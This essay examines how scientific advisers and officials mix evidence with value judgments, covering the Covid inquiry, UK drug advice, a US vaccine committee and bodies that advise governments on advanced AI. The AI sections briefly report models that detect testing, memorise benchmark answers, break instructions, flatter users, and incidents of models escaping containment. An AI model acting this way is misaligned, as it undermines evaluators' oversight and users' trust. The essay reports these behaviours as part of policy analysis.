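Officials have good reasons to behave like this. In 1983 the US Supreme Court told judges to defer most to an agency when it makes predictions at the frontiers of science. An administrator who admits that she weighed children's health against factory jobs invites a lawsuit and a hostile hearing in Congress. If she reports that the data support a limit of, say, 0.1 parts per million, her critics need a toxicologist to challenge her. Wagner accepts that some agencies do this unintentionally, but considers the charade rational under the existing rules.

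Wagner argues that disguising policy choices as science is partly responsible for long delays, because experts debate incomplete science while no one asks the policy question. By 1987, agencies had issued less than 15% of the standards they needed under laws that based limits on science. When Congress instead based limits on what technology could achieve, agencies issued on average three times as many standards in the same time. This comparison suggests that relying on science slowed agencies down, but it cannot show how much of the delay came from disguising policy and how much from a shortage of data.

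In *The Reverse Science Charade* (2003), Conrad, a lawyer for the American Chemistry Council, called her thesis "fundamentally correct in many cases". His agreement is weaker support than it looks, because chemical companies had their own reasons to welcome the idea that regulators overstate their science.

Wagner's remedy is a law that makes agencies separate science from policy and lets courts check whether they have done so accurately. No court could enforce a complete separation, since some value judgments are hidden in data that others produced. But a judge could easily check whether an agency had disclosed that it chose one dose model over another.

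### "Following the science"

British ministers did something similar in 2020, except that they pointed to outside advisers instead of disguising the work of their own staff. They used the phrase "following the science", or a variation of it, at 15 of the 30 government press conferences held between 17 March and 17 April, according to the second report of the UK Covid-19 Inquiry, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C* (Hallett, 2025). The inquiry's chair, the former judge Heather Hallett, concluded that the phrase obscured ministers' accountability by implying that scientists had dictated their decisions. Patrick Vallance, the government's chief scientific adviser at the time, told her that it "elided the advice with the policy".

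Boris Johnson, then prime minister, said he had understood the difference since 28 February, when a conversation with the chief medical officer, Chris Whitty, persuaded him that only elected politicians could settle the moral and political dilemmas ahead. The press conferences that were counted began more than two weeks later, so by his own account the slogan misdescribed how he was making decisions.

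Northern Ireland's health minister, Robin Swann, denied that the phrase put too much responsibility on scientists. He said that scientists offered advice, and politicians considered it and decided. That was the correct procedure, but people watching the press conferences at home could not see it. Scientists stood next to ministers, while nobody was there to speak for the economic evidence.

Hallett would prefer "informed by the science", though she admits it still leaves out the competing factors. A minister could use that phrase just as easily to avoid responsibility for a decision. Nicola Sturgeon, Scotland's first minister, was more candid on 23 April when she told the public that science would never be exact and that her government would have to make "very careful judgments". She could also have said which considerations she was weighing against each other.

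### What the rules require

Three sets of rules are meant to keep the roles of adviser and decision maker separate. The shortest is the British government's *Principles of scientific advice to government* (2010). Advisers must respect the government's democratic mandate to base decisions on a wide range of factors. Ministers must not prejudge advice, or criticise or reject it before publication. A minister inclined to reject a committee's advice should normally meet its chair before making a final decision. The government should also explain its decisions publicly, "particularly when the decision is not consistent with scientific advice". The *Principles* cover independent advisers but not government employees such as Vallance.

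The UK Government's 2021 code of practice for advisory committees includes the principles as an annex and adds detail. Committees must give advice in writing, and if they give it orally in an emergency, they should follow up with a written version. The advice should explain the committee's reasoning, state its assumptions and identify the risk management principles it applied. A committee that advises on ethical questions should also disclose what process or expertise it relied on.

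In the United States, the Federal Advisory Committee Act of 1972 reserves decisions for the president or another federal officer. It requires each committee to be "fairly balanced in terms of the points of view represented" and the functions it performs. Agencies must also prevent whoever appoints the members from improperly influencing the committee's advice.

| | UK principles (2010) | UK code (2021) | US Act (1972) |
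|---|---|---|---|
| Publication | Advice, unless there is an overriding reason such as national security | Final advice, agendas and minutes, with recorded reasons for withholding advice | Open meetings and public records, with exemptions |
| Rejecting advice | Minister normally meets the chair and explains publicly | As in the principles | President must reply to public reports from presidential committees within a year, but officials have no general duty to reply |
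| Value premises | No requirement | Options based on social, ethical or economic considerations kept separate from those based on evidence | Balanced points of view among the members, but no requirement for the advice itself |
| Enforcement | Complaint to a chief scientific adviser | Guidance, with recorded reasons for exceptions | Lawsuits |

The British code comes closest to requiring a record of value premises. A committee that followed it would disclose many of its assumptions, but would not have to say where its value premises came from or what would change if they were different. None of the rules requires the official to state her own value premises.

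The duty to explain also falls most heavily on decisions to reject advice, when decisions to accept it need explaining more. A minister who rejects advice has to meet the chair and face questions, and everyone can see that she made a choice. If she accepts it, she can say that she followed the experts, and the value assumptions in the advice become government policy without anyone having defended them.

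### Sacking an adviser

David Nutt, a psychopharmacologist, chaired the council that advises British ministers on classifying illegal drugs. In 2008 the council recommended keeping cannabis in class C, the lowest class. The home secretary, Jacqui Smith, moved it to class B because she was worried about the effect of stronger strains on mental health and preferred to err on the side of caution. Nutt criticised the decision, and in a lecture published in October 2009 he argued that alcohol and tobacco did more harm than cannabis, LSD or ecstasy. Smith's successor, Alan Johnson, dismissed him, writing that nobody could be both a government adviser and a campaigner against government policy. Several other members of the council resigned.

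Voters could tell that Smith was responsible for the decision on cannabis, because the council had published its advice and she had rejected it in her own name. She based her decision on a judgment about which mistake would be worse, and elected officials are entitled to make such judgments.

Nutt's ranking of drugs contained value judgments too. It drew on a 2007 scale that scored each drug on nine kinds of harm, including physical damage, dependence and costs to society, and averaged the scores with equal weights. Equal weighting was a choice, as it was with the Denver police bullets, and somebody who cared mainly about addiction might have ranked the drugs differently. The quarrel was at least partly about how to weigh harms and how much evidence to require, although it looked like science against politics.

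The 2010 principles appeared five months after the dismissal. They let advisers publicise their advice even when it seems inconsistent with government policy, which would have helped Nutt. But they also forbid both sides "to undermine mutual trust", and a home secretary could have cited that clause to justify the same dismissal. Ministers need some power to replace advisers, but if they use it against critics, the public learns less when the council next agrees with the minister, because its members may be afraid to disagree.

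### Masks and hospital supplies

In early 2020, American officials told the public that masks did not work. They were advising citizens directly, so the rules for committees did not apply. They were also trying to save scarce masks for hospitals.

The surgeon general, Jerome Adams, came close to saying this on 29 February, when he told people to stop buying masks because health workers needed them. But in the same message he said masks did not work for the general public. If that had been true, people would have given up nothing by not buying them, and he would have had no trade-off to explain.

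Most people would probably have accepted the value judgment that nurses should get masks before shoppers. But officials presented the advice as a finding about masks, so no politician had to defend the rationing or explain why the country had so few masks. The advice of 3 April shows that officials could have been open from the start. It recommended cloth coverings for the public and explicitly reserved surgical masks for health workers.

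### What ministers asked of SAGE

SAGE, the British emergency committee, met 105 times between January 2020 and February 2022. Hallett praises its work but says that advisers often did not know what ministers wanted, and that the public did not know what ministers had done with the advice.

Participants told her that the government had not clearly stated its objectives or its "red lines". John Edmunds, who worked on SAGE's modelling, said his group was slow to model lockdowns in detail in early March because he was not sure such measures were politically acceptable. This fits the February minutes, in which members called restrictions on movement "draconian". In both cases the scientists guessed what ministers and the public would tolerate, and studied fewer options as a result.

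According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Inquiry publishes second report and 19 recommendations* (2025), modelling shows that a lockdown a week earlier would have meant about 23,000 fewer deaths in England by July. The inquiry blames the governments for that delay. The modellers started slowly, but that does not excuse the ministers, who could have told them to examine a lockdown whether or not ministers expected to impose one.

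Commissioning improved later. At first, departments sent questions directly to SAGE's sub-groups, some too vague to answer and others too detailed for the available evidence. In the summer of 2020 officials began to sort and track the requests. From December the head of the government's COVID-19 taskforce attended meetings, which gave the scientists a better idea of which policies were conceivable. But advisers who know what a minister will accept may stop examining anything else, so ministers should avoid ruling out options before they have seen the consequences.

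Information also got lost on the way back to ministers. SAGE gave its written advice as minutes that stated a consensus and left out minority views. Mark Woolhouse, an epidemiologist on the modelling group, thought this gave policymakers too few options and steered them toward one decision. Jonathan Van-Tam, then a deputy chief medical officer, replied that a prime minister faced with several opinions would just ask his senior advisers which one to believe, and so rely on one person's view. Hallett largely sides with Van-Tam, and found that reaching a consensus delayed advice by two days at most. But she wants future minutes to give levels of confidence, explain the uncertainties and offer a range of options.

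Van-Tam argues persuasively against handing a prime minister a pile of conflicting opinions, but his argument leaves room for one paragraph on where the members differed and why. The 2021 code already expects this from committees that cannot agree. Confidence ratings alone would not be enough, because two members can be equally confident in an estimate and still disagree about what to do.

In the autumn of 2020, ministers used SAGE's worst-case scenarios in their public case for a second lockdown. These scenarios describe the worst that could realistically happen if nobody acted. When the worst did not happen, newspapers and some politicians attacked the modellers for a failed prediction, although ministers had chosen how to use the figures.

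The public could not see what ministers weighed against the science either. Economic concerns significantly influenced the easing of restrictions that summer, but the government published SAGE's papers and not the economic advice. Some of that advice had little analysis behind it. The Treasury never estimated the overall cost of a lockdown, or of going without one, because it thought the uncertainties were too great. In September 2020 a briefing for the chancellor described a short "circuit breaker" lockdown as "catastrophic" for the economy without analysing what would happen to the economy if infections kept rising. A chancellor reading it could believe he was balancing health against money when he had seen the economic cost of only one option.

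Advisers must also answer for their advice. Vallance admitted that scientists had been "wrong" to think they could adjust restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable wave of infections, according to the BBC. That was an error in the scientific advice, and ministers could not reasonably have been expected to spot it. When ministers say they are following the science, they make it harder to tell scientists' errors from their own.

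### Replacing a whole committee

In June 2025 the US health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., removed all 17 members of the federal vaccine committee and appointed his own. He accused the old committee of persistent conflicts of interest. The new committee voted to weaken the recommendations for hepatitis B vaccine in newborns and for COVID-19 vaccines.

Medical groups sued, and on 16 March 2026 federal judge Brian Murphy found that Kennedy had not met the Act's balance requirement. He called the choices "distinctly unqualified". Murphy blocked 13 appointees and set aside the new committee's votes, as Raymond (2026) reported in *US appeals court weighs block on Kennedy's vaccine panel appointments*. He also blocked the CDC's January decision to recommend fewer routine childhood vaccines. The administration appealed only against the ruling on the appointees. At a hearing on 6 October, the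 chief appeals judge complained that Murphy had not explained why the law allowed him to block them.

The committee had not met since March and had cancelled two meetings. Government lawyers said that it lacked a quorum and that Kennedy was reluctant to appoint anyone else whom a court might block. *CDC vaccine policy recommendations grind to a halt under Health Secretary Kennedy* (Stobbe, 2026) described one result in September. Regulators had approved a new flu vaccine that tested well in older adults, but the CDC's system for recommending vaccines had stalled. *ACIP disruption leaves vaccine policy questions unresolved* (IDSA Reporter, 2026) reported that the disruption was still unresolved on 10 November.

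An elected administration is entitled to reject expert advice, and Kennedy's supporters can argue that it is also entitled to advisers who share its priorities. In May 2025 Kennedy ended the recommendation of COVID-19 vaccines for healthy children and pregnant women without waiting for the committee to vote. Whatever its merits, that decision was plainly his. Once he had chosen the whole committee, he could present similar policies as its expert advice. This is very close to Wagner's charade, except that an agency exaggerates the science it has, while a secretary who picks every committee member can influence what the experts say.

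This committee gives advice, but its votes also determine by law which vaccines a federal programme provides free to children. Most private insurers must also cover a vaccine once the CDC adopts the committee's recommendation. A secretary who controls the committee's membership therefore controls decisions that formally belong to someone else.

The balance requirement gave the medical groups grounds to sue, which the British principles would not have done. But a court can annul a committee's votes without being able to provide better advice, and the country went at least seven months without any from this committee. The requirement is also vague about what needs balancing. A vaccine committee could benefit from members who disagree about how to weigh a rare side effect against a common disease, but it does not need to balance members who accept well-established findings with members who dispute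 them.

### Confidential advice and the audit trail

Advisers and ministers need some privacy from the public to be candid. A scientist may want to try out an idea she will later abandon, and a minister may want to ask a basic question without the press reporting it. Vallance's private notes record that Johnson found relative and absolute risk almost impossible to understand. If ministers expect their questions to become public, they may stop asking them and then act on advice they have misunderstood.

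Publication lets outsiders find mistakes and unstated value premises while there is still time to act on them. According to Hallett, most SAGE participants who gave evidence on the point would have welcomed it, which weakens the claim that advisers need secrecy to speak freely. One member of Independent SAGE said the group was created mainly because SAGE's membership and papers were kept secret early on. But publishing names exposed some scientists to serious abuse, and Whitty warned that the best ones might refuse to advise if it put their families at risk.

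Britain had already faced this problem over bovine spongiform encephalopathy (BSE), or mad cow disease. In 1989 a working party under the zoologist Richard Southwood judged it most unlikely that BSE would affect people, but added that the implications would be extremely serious if this judgment was wrong. People remembered the reassurance but largely forgot the warning. The working party also recommended keeping certain offal out of baby food without properly explaining why adults could go on eating it. In 1996 the government announced a probable link between BSE and a fatal brain disease in people, which has killed 178 in Britain.

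Recommendations that followed the 2000 report of a public inquiry into BSE included having a committee keep an audit trail, a record of how it reached its advice, and release it later. This was a middle course between secrecy and immediate publication. Under the 2021 code, the committee's secretariat must document meetings in enough detail to show how members reached their decisions. If members work on a text over several meetings, the secretariat keeps the earlier drafts with the minutes. Sensitive material can go in a closed annex, and the published minutes normally do not attribute comments to individuals.

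An audit trail like this would have shown later readers whether Southwood's group had discussed adults' food and why its advice covered only babies'. It also gives members a reason to be careful, because they know someone will eventually read the record.

A promise to publish advice later is weak if it sets no date. Before the pandemic, the government released SAGE's minutes only when an emergency was over. This was tolerable for short emergencies such as a flood or a volcanic ash cloud, but the COVID-19 emergency lasted two years. The government first published the COVID-19 minutes on 29 May 2020, four months after the first meeting and two months after the lockdown began. From then on it usually published them within two weeks. A committee should therefore set the release date when it gives the advice, so that nobody can delay publication by prolonging the emergency.

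Hallett recommended that governments routinely publish scientific, economic and social advice during a major emergency, with exceptions for reasons such as national security, personal safety and commercial confidentiality. The Cabinet Office's reply, *UK Government Response to the Covid-19 Inquiry Module 2 Report* (2026), supports openness but makes no specific promise about economic advice. SAGE's papers will appear "as and when appropriate". The government of the day will decide what to withhold by considering the nature of the emergency, how mature the advice is, and public opinion. Public opinion is a poor reason for secrecy, since a minister could use it to withhold any advice that would make her decision unpopular.

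Advisory bodies should keep their discussions private, and their members' names too where there are threats, but they should rarely withhold the final advice or the value premises behind it. When the advice must stay secret, an audit trail matters even more, because an inspector or a legislative committee may later have to reconstruct the decision from that record alone.

Confidentiality never justifies keeping the reasoning behind advice from the decision makers. In Northern Ireland, the ministers who jointly ran the government did not receive the minutes of their own scientific advisory group. Michelle O'Neill, the deputy first minister, told the inquiry she was still unsure whether the officials who briefed ministers had been giving their own interpretation of SAGE's advice or the views of their counterparts elsewhere in the UK. Hallett also found no evidence that ministers had asked for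 the papers. Ministers would have had trouble explaining publicly why they accepted advice without seeing its basis.

### The official's written reply

The British principles require a public explanation but do not specify what should be in it. Officials could meet that duty with a short written reply, published with the advice or kept in the audit trail if the advice is secret.

The official's reply should state her decision and the value premise behind it, even when she accepts every recommendation, because accepting the committee's advice makes its value premises hers. If she rejects the advice, she should say whether she disputes an estimate, wants a different standard of evidence or weighs the consequences differently. She has democratic authority over the weights, but her preference does not make an estimate more accurate, so she should name her evidence if she disputes one. She should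 also list any other advice that influenced her, such as a Treasury paper, and publish it on the same terms.

The invented figures for the Thames Barrier show how brief a reply could be. The committee has recommended the higher barrier, and the minister disagrees:

> I accept the committee's estimates of sea level and of what each barrier would withstand. The committee counted damaging floods as a loss of 40 points, but I count them as 30 because most of the buildings at risk are warehouses that can be emptied in time. On that basis the lower barrier is slightly better, so I have decided to build it. I will reconsider if the chance of a rise above 70 cm goes over one in three.

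Anyone can check this, including the one-in-three limit, at which the lower barrier's expected loss (10 + ⅓ × 30) equals the higher barrier's 20. The committee can object if the warehouses cannot be emptied in time, and voters who live behind them can object to the figure of 30. If London floods, nobody can claim that the scientists chose the lower barrier.

Many officials will not want to state their value premises. The incentives Wagner describes apply to them too, since a stated value premise is easier to attack in court or in an election than a technical finding. Some will write that they "carefully considered all relevant factors", which commits them to nothing. Legislators could make it safer to be open by telling courts to accept any value premise that the law permits, and to intervene when an official has passed one off as a finding. Committees can help by giving the switch point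 in their advice, because a minister who has read that the answer changes at 33 points will find it awkward not to say which side of 33 she is on.

In an emergency, the reply can be two sentences long. In February 2020, the US health secretary could have written: "We do not know how well masks protect the public. Until factories can make more, I am keeping them for hospitals, because losing nurses would lead to more deaths."

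## How bodies that advise on advanced AI present their findings

Governments can now get advice on advanced AI from several bodies, most of them only a few years old. These bodies mainly study general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots and coding agents that can do many kinds of task. Their advice, like any other, mixes evidence with value premises. But the technology also changes between reports, and AI companies employ many of the experts and hold much of the evidence.

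### Who asks for the advice and who replies

The UN General Assembly created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI in August 2025 and appointed 40 experts to it for three years. They first met in March 2026 and published a report in July. The governments at the 2023 AI Safety Summit in Bletchley, England, had already commissioned a separate series of reports. More than 100 experts contributed to the latest edition, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and Prunkl, 2026). Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated a representative to advise those experts.

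The EU's AI Act set up a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts, according to the European Commission. They support the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the Act's rules on general-purpose models. Researchers at Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) work for a government department and test AI models themselves.

| | UN panel | International AI Safety Report | EU Scientific Panel | AISI |
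|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who commissions the advice? | UN General Assembly | Governments at the Bletchley summit | EU law, for the AI Office and national authorities | British government |
| May it recommend? | No | It summarises evidence and leaves policy to governments | It advises on enforcement and can issue alerts | It can advise ministers directly |
| How does it report confidence and disagreement? | Ordinary words, a list of evidence gaps, and a "broad consensus" | One text, over which the experts have full discretion | A majority vote for an alert, with written reasons | Results of its own tests |
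| Does it state value premises? | Not separately | Not separately | An alert need not include them | Ministers set its priorities |
| Who must reply? | Nobody | Nobody | The AI Office reports any formal measures to a board of member states, but need not act | Nobody in public |

Governments approve the IPCC's summaries line by line, and in Berlin in 2014 several of them deleted awkward findings. The experts who wrote the two international AI reports had full discretion over the content, so no government could do the same. But governments that have not argued over a text also have less of a stake in it, and none of them has to say how it will respond to either report.

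The two reports are not independent of each other. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites that report for one of its main arguments. An official who finds the argument in both reports should therefore count it only once.

AISI's value premises come partly from ministers. When they changed its name from the AI Safety Institute in February 2025, they announced that it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. Anyone who thinks biased algorithms are the bigger problem can hold ministers responsible for that choice. But as an in-house body, AISI also publishes government policy. Its website carries a *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security* as well as its research, so readers have to notice whether it is reporting a test or speaking for the government.

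### Recommendations in a report that makes none

The UN panel follows the IPCC in calling its work policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive. Yet its *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) contains several sentences that tell governments what to do or come close to it. Each depends on a value premise that the panel does not state.

| What the panel writes | What evidence can show | Value premise required |
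|---|---|---|
| AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are a change that "demands action" | Existing checks miss some of the ways agents fail | Acting too late is worse than acting needlessly |
| The "most urgent governance shift" is from moderating content to regulating how systems are built | Design choices make systems more or less manipulative | Manipulation deserves regulators' time more than rival problems do |
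| A ban on generative AI for all minors would conflict with its benefits for them | Some educational and medical uses help children | Those benefits are worth the remaining risk |
| A UN platform is a "promising option" for talks with AI companies | Existing meetings are partial and irregular | Every country should have a say, even if agreement takes longer |

The last suggestion may well be right, but UN staff run the panel's secretariat, so the panel also has an institutional interest in it.

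The panel's strongest value judgment is its wish that society "do not build and deploy systems with a potential for catastrophic harm". Taken literally, this would rule out a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, however much good it did. The panel also calls the potential benefits of AI "enormous", so it probably meant something milder, such as ruling out systems with a serious chance of such harm. An official would then need to know how high a chance is too high, but the panel gives no figure and doesn't say at what point its advice would change.

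The General Assembly made one value judgment for the panel by excluding military AI. The panel reports this and quotes the resolution, so readers know what was left out and who decided this. SAGE did not tell its readers when it left lockdowns out of its early work.

The panel is less open about disagreement, although its mandate includes documenting it. The panel states in a disclaimer that no member is expected to endorse every point, but readers cannot tell which points some members rejected, or why. It writes that some experts see recent election cases as AI-enabled interference and others contest this, but it does not explain whether they disagree about what happened or about what counts as interference.

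The panel does better on economics. It explains that forecasts diverge because economists make different assumptions about how fast firms will adopt AI and how many new tasks AI will create. It also reports that employment fell by roughly 15% in relative terms among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, while effects in Denmark were near zero. The panel takes this contrast as evidence that institutions matter. That may be right, but the panel does not limit the Danish result to young workers, so some of the gap could come from comparing different groups.

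### The cost of waiting for evidence

Both international reports describe an "evidence dilemma", a form of inductive risk that governments face. Officials can make important decisions about AI now, on thin evidence, or wait for better evidence and find that it is too late to intervene.

Part of the dilemma is factual. The United Nations panel gives several reasons to expect evidence to arrive late. AI models improve faster than researchers can build tests for them. Some models have memorised the answers to public tests, and some can detect when researchers are testing them. The rest depends on values, because somebody has to decide how bad a needless restriction is compared with a late one.

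The panel observes that mistakes with AI "are not always reversible", which suggests that it worries more about acting late than about acting early. But deaths that occur while regulators hold back a useful medical system are also irreversible. The dilemma therefore shows that waiting causes harm, but not that it causes more harm than acting.

When UN Secretary-General António Guterres launched the report, he supplied the judgment it lacked, telling governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). It was proper for him to make that judgment rather than the panel, since he holds a political office and the panel does not. But he also said "The science is here", which made his judgment sound like the panel's finding. The panel in fact lists seven areas in which it cannot yet draw confident conclusions, including jobs and the use of AI to make biological weapons.

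Officials can partly avoid the dilemma by choosing measures that need less evidence. A duty to report serious incidents produces evidence that governments lack, and it costs a company little if its models turn out to be safe. A mistaken ban costs much more. An advisory body could rank the available measures by how much evidence each would need. Ashford made a similar distinction between warning residents about a chemical and closing the factory.

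### Who is missing from the definition?

A report's definition of its subject can contain a value judgment. *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI* (Salvaggio, 2026) compares the UN panel's definition of AI with three earlier official ones.

| Definition | How people appear in it |
|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Systems have "human-defined objectives" and are "designed to operate" with some autonomy |
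| OECD, 2023 | Objectives are "explicit or implicit", and the reference to design has gone |
| EU AI Act, 2024 | Objectives are still "explicit or implicit", but "designed to operate" is back |
| UN panel, 2026 | Systems "perceive, learn and act", with no mention of designers or objectives |

Salvaggio argues that governments will copy the panel's definition and, with it, a habit of overlooking the people who build AI. The panel gives him some support elsewhere when it writes that because people prefer responses that agree with them, "AI chatbots have developed sycophancy", meaning a tendency to flatter. It doesn't mention there that companies trained the chatbots on those preferences.

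The charge is overstated if applied to the whole report. Salvaggio himself praises a passage that attributes harm mainly to decisions about design and deployment. The panel also writes that AI persuasion is "engineered, not inevitable", and that private firms decide what data to use and when to release a model. He is less convincing when he traces the definition to Bengio's concern about human extinction, because his own comparison shows that the OECD had dropped "human-defined" by 2023, before the panel existed.

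The panel would probably argue that a definition should describe what systems do and leave responsibility to the rules that use it, though this is inferred from its report and not from a published reply. AI agents sometimes violate their instructions, so if a law covered only systems with human-defined objectives, a company might argue that an agent pursuing some other goal was exempt. According to Mila, the Montreal research institute that Bengio founded, the panel's co-chairs have also described the report as a common baseline of evidence for governments everywhere. They might fear that the report would lose that role if its definition seemed to assign blame.

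This defence justifies omitting human-defined objectives from the definition, but not omitting human design, because people still build and deploy an agent that may depart from the goals its developers intended. The panel could begin its definition of AI with "machine systems that people design, train and deploy" and keep the rest of its text without excluding any system it now covers.

### How many experts make an alert?

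According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 90 Alerts of Systemic Risks by the Scientific Panel*, the EU's Scientific Panel may send the AI Office a qualified alert, a formal warning about a general-purpose model. The panel needs "reason to suspect" that the model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level", or that it meets the AI Act's conditions for a model with systemic risk. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The Commission can then investigate, but does not have to.

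Lawmakers set a low evidential threshold for an alert, "reason to suspect". The detailed rules add a voting requirement. Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* requires a decision by at least a simple majority of the members, or 31 of the 60. A recital reproduced in Springlex (2025) gives the reason that an alert could have serious implications for the company that provides the model. The recital mentions the harm from a mistaken alert but not the harm from failing to issue a needed one.

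The members could also agree on all the evidence and still fail to issue a worthwhile alert. Suppose an investigation has downsides worth 1 point whatever it finds, and prevents harm worth 20 points if the model is dangerous. An alert that leads to an investigation is then worthwhile if the chance of danger is above 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. Suppose every member puts the chance at 10%. Twenty-five of them take "suspect" to mean that danger is a real possibility, and vote for the alert. The other 35 take it to mean that danger is more likely than not, and vote against.

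The rules let the panel adopt more specific procedures. It could ask members to write down their estimate and threshold when they vote, and it could tell the AI Office when a large minority wanted an alert. The Office could then see whether members disagreed about the model or about the meaning of a word.

The panel also helps the AI Office get evidence from companies. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, from November 2026, describes questions that the panel contributed to formal requests to the AI developers OpenAI and Anthropic. The requests covered every recent incident in which a model had escaped the environment meant to contain it, any effects on the EU, and what the companies had since changed. The UN panel has no comparable way to question companies through a regulator.

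### Europe's separate ethics advice

The European Commission gets scientific and ethical advice from different bodies, and in both areas it separates analysis from recommendations. For science, a consortium of academies called SAPEA reviews the evidence, and the Group of Chief Scientific Advisors makes recommendations. In July 2023, for example, the commissioners asked for advice on the use of AI in research, and SAPEA published its evidence review, *Successful and timely uptake of artificial intelligence in science in the EU*, in April 2024. For ethics, a support body called SAEGE gathers knowledge and analysis, and the European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies recommends policy. The ethics group reports to the Commission's president and the other commissioners, according to the Commission's *Call for applications for the selection of members*, and it can choose some of its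 own topics.

Interest groups have a third channel. *The Advisory Forum* (2026) describes a 174-member body under the AI Act that must balance commercial and non-commercial interests. Companies and campaigners can argue their case there without presenting themselves as neutral experts.

This arrangement helps officials because they can read a review of the evidence that makes no recommendations and then see what others concluded from it. But the chief scientific advisers also recommend policies, so they need value premises as much as the ethicists do. They may overlook their own premises if they assume ethics is another group's job.

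On 16 November 2026 the two groups issued a joint statement, *The next phase of artificial intelligence*, on the website of the Ethics Advice Mechanism. DG Humana's *When advisers say AI must protect human agency, whose agency do they mean?* (2026) reports that the Commission's news page called this an unusual step. The two groups recommend keeping existing laws strong, matching the pace of development to the danger, expanding Europe's capacity to evaluate AI independently, and building a system for learning from failures and near misses.

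Joint advice should make its value premises easy to find, and the abstract states some of them. One is that risky, highly autonomous or hard-to-reverse deployments should face stronger testing and human oversight than others. An official can disagree with the weight this premise gives to irreversible harm.

Other premises conflict or remain vague. The groups call safety and security "absolute prerequisites" for developing AI, but also ask for a "proportionate, risk-based approach", which involves trade-offs that an absolute requirement would rule out. Their aim of protecting "human agency" is vague, since a patient who wants an AI doctor and a nurse who does not want to work under one could both appeal to it.

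The abstract also combines independence from the companies that develop AI with independence from developers outside Europe. Someone could want the first for safety reasons without caring whether the testers were European. The case for the second also depends on a judgment about how much Europe should give up for its autonomy.

The abstract does not show which group vouches for which claim. For instance, the claim "Traditional guard rails no longer suffice" combines an estimate of how well current rules work with a standard for what would be enough. In future joint statements, the scientists could sign the estimates, the ethicists the standards, and both groups the recommendations.

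### Evidence that companies hold

Outsiders cannot repeat most research on the strongest AI models because they do not have the models, whereas a toxicologist who doubts a rat study can usually repeat it. The United Nations panel reports that private companies produced 91% of notable AI models in 2025. Companies also design most of the methods for testing their models' safety, and government experts mainly receive the results companies choose to share.

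Even an independent evaluator with good access may not be able to publish what it sees. Suppose an evaluator uses a company's internal data to estimate that the company's models are improving twice as fast as a year earlier. The company lets the evaluator publish the estimate but redacts most of the evidence for it, saying the details could help other developers go faster.

That reason might be sound, but it would also be convenient for a company with competitors, and the company would be judging a matter of public interest in which it had a stake. A government body could read the full evidence in confidence and decide for itself how much to publish. A later inquiry could then use the body's audit trail to see what the redactions covered.

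The estimate would still be worth using, because without it an adviser might have only the company's own account. She should tell the minister that the evaluator saw evidence she has not seen, and check whether her recommendation would change if progress had become 1.5 times or three times as fast.

Many of the people best able to interpret such evidence work for AI companies. The UN panel's members serve in a personal capacity and have promised not to take instructions from any government or other source. But employees who take no instructions can still see the world much as their employers do, as the research on toxicologists suggests. The report lists members by country and not by employer, so Silvio Savarese, who has led AI research at the American software company Salesforce, appears only as a member from Italy. The panel would lose a good deal of knowledge if it excluded such people,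 but it could disclose their employers by adding one line next to each name.

### The forecasting record

Advice on AI depends heavily on forecasts, because a report may be out of date before governments act on it. The UN panel cites a finding that the length of certain software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. Its next annual report is due for a meeting in May 2027, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page. That is ten months after the first. If the trend continued, the tasks would by then be between 2.7 and 5.7 times as long:

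2^(10 ÷ 7) ≈ 2.7 and 2^(10 ÷ 4) ≈ 5.7

The panel plans to publish shorter briefs between its annual reports, which should help. It could also state which conclusions would change if AI systems passed a particular level of capability, so that officials know when to stop relying on them.

The United Nations panel writes that AI is developing faster than experts had expected. In 2025, for example, several AI systems reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a competition for school students, significantly earlier than many experts had predicted. The best score on FrontierMath, a harder test of mathematical reasoning, rose from 19% in January 2025 to 88% by the time the panel reported. The leading AI companies' combined annualised revenue grew from about $2 billion in 2023 to more than $70 billion in 2026.

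Growth like this makes it harder to know how far to discount experts with a financial interest. Company leaders gain from high expectations, but they also see results that outsiders cannot, so a minister who discounts their forecasts could end up further from the truth. Even a run of accurate forecasts would not prove that company leaders know more, because anyone who always expects rapid growth will be right during a boom.

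A good record of forecasting the pace of progress also does not show who is right about catastrophe. A forecast of revenue or a test score soon proves right or wrong, but nobody can score a 5% estimate of disaster from a single outcome. Someone who predicted test scores well may also know little about whether a capable system would be dangerous. The earlier underestimates still give advisers good reason to test their advice against faster progress than most experts expect. Advisers could also publish a few dated forecasts with each report and score them in the next, which would give officials a better basis for trust than the members' job titles.

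### Advice that AI systems help to write

Advisory bodies can use AI to find studies, summarise them and draft text. The United Nations panel reports that AI assistance can cut the work of screening scientific literature by roughly 60% in some settings. A committee that must report within a month will therefore have a strong reason to use it.

Each of these tasks involves value judgments, even the screening. Suppose a search finds 5,000 papers, of which 200 are relevant, and an AI screening tool catches 95% of the relevant ones, missing ten. This matters little if the ten are a random selection, but AI models work worse in most languages than in English, so the missing papers may come mostly from countries whose experience is already underrepresented in the advice. Somebody also has to decide how many missed papers are acceptable.

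Wording is harder to check. In 2020 critics could ask the US vaccine committee why it had called thousands of extra deaths "minimal". If an AI system had chosen the word and the members had let it stand, they might have had no reason to give. Asking them to list their value premises would not have revealed the one behind "minimal", because no member would have consciously adopted it.

The UN panel's own findings suggest how such choices could go wrong. The panel cites evidence that language models reflect their creators' ideology and rate countries with tighter media control more favourably. People also tend to mistake fluent, confident text for reliable text. Chatbots tend to agree with their users, so a chair who asks one for help with a draft may mistake a better-written version of her own views for a second opinion.

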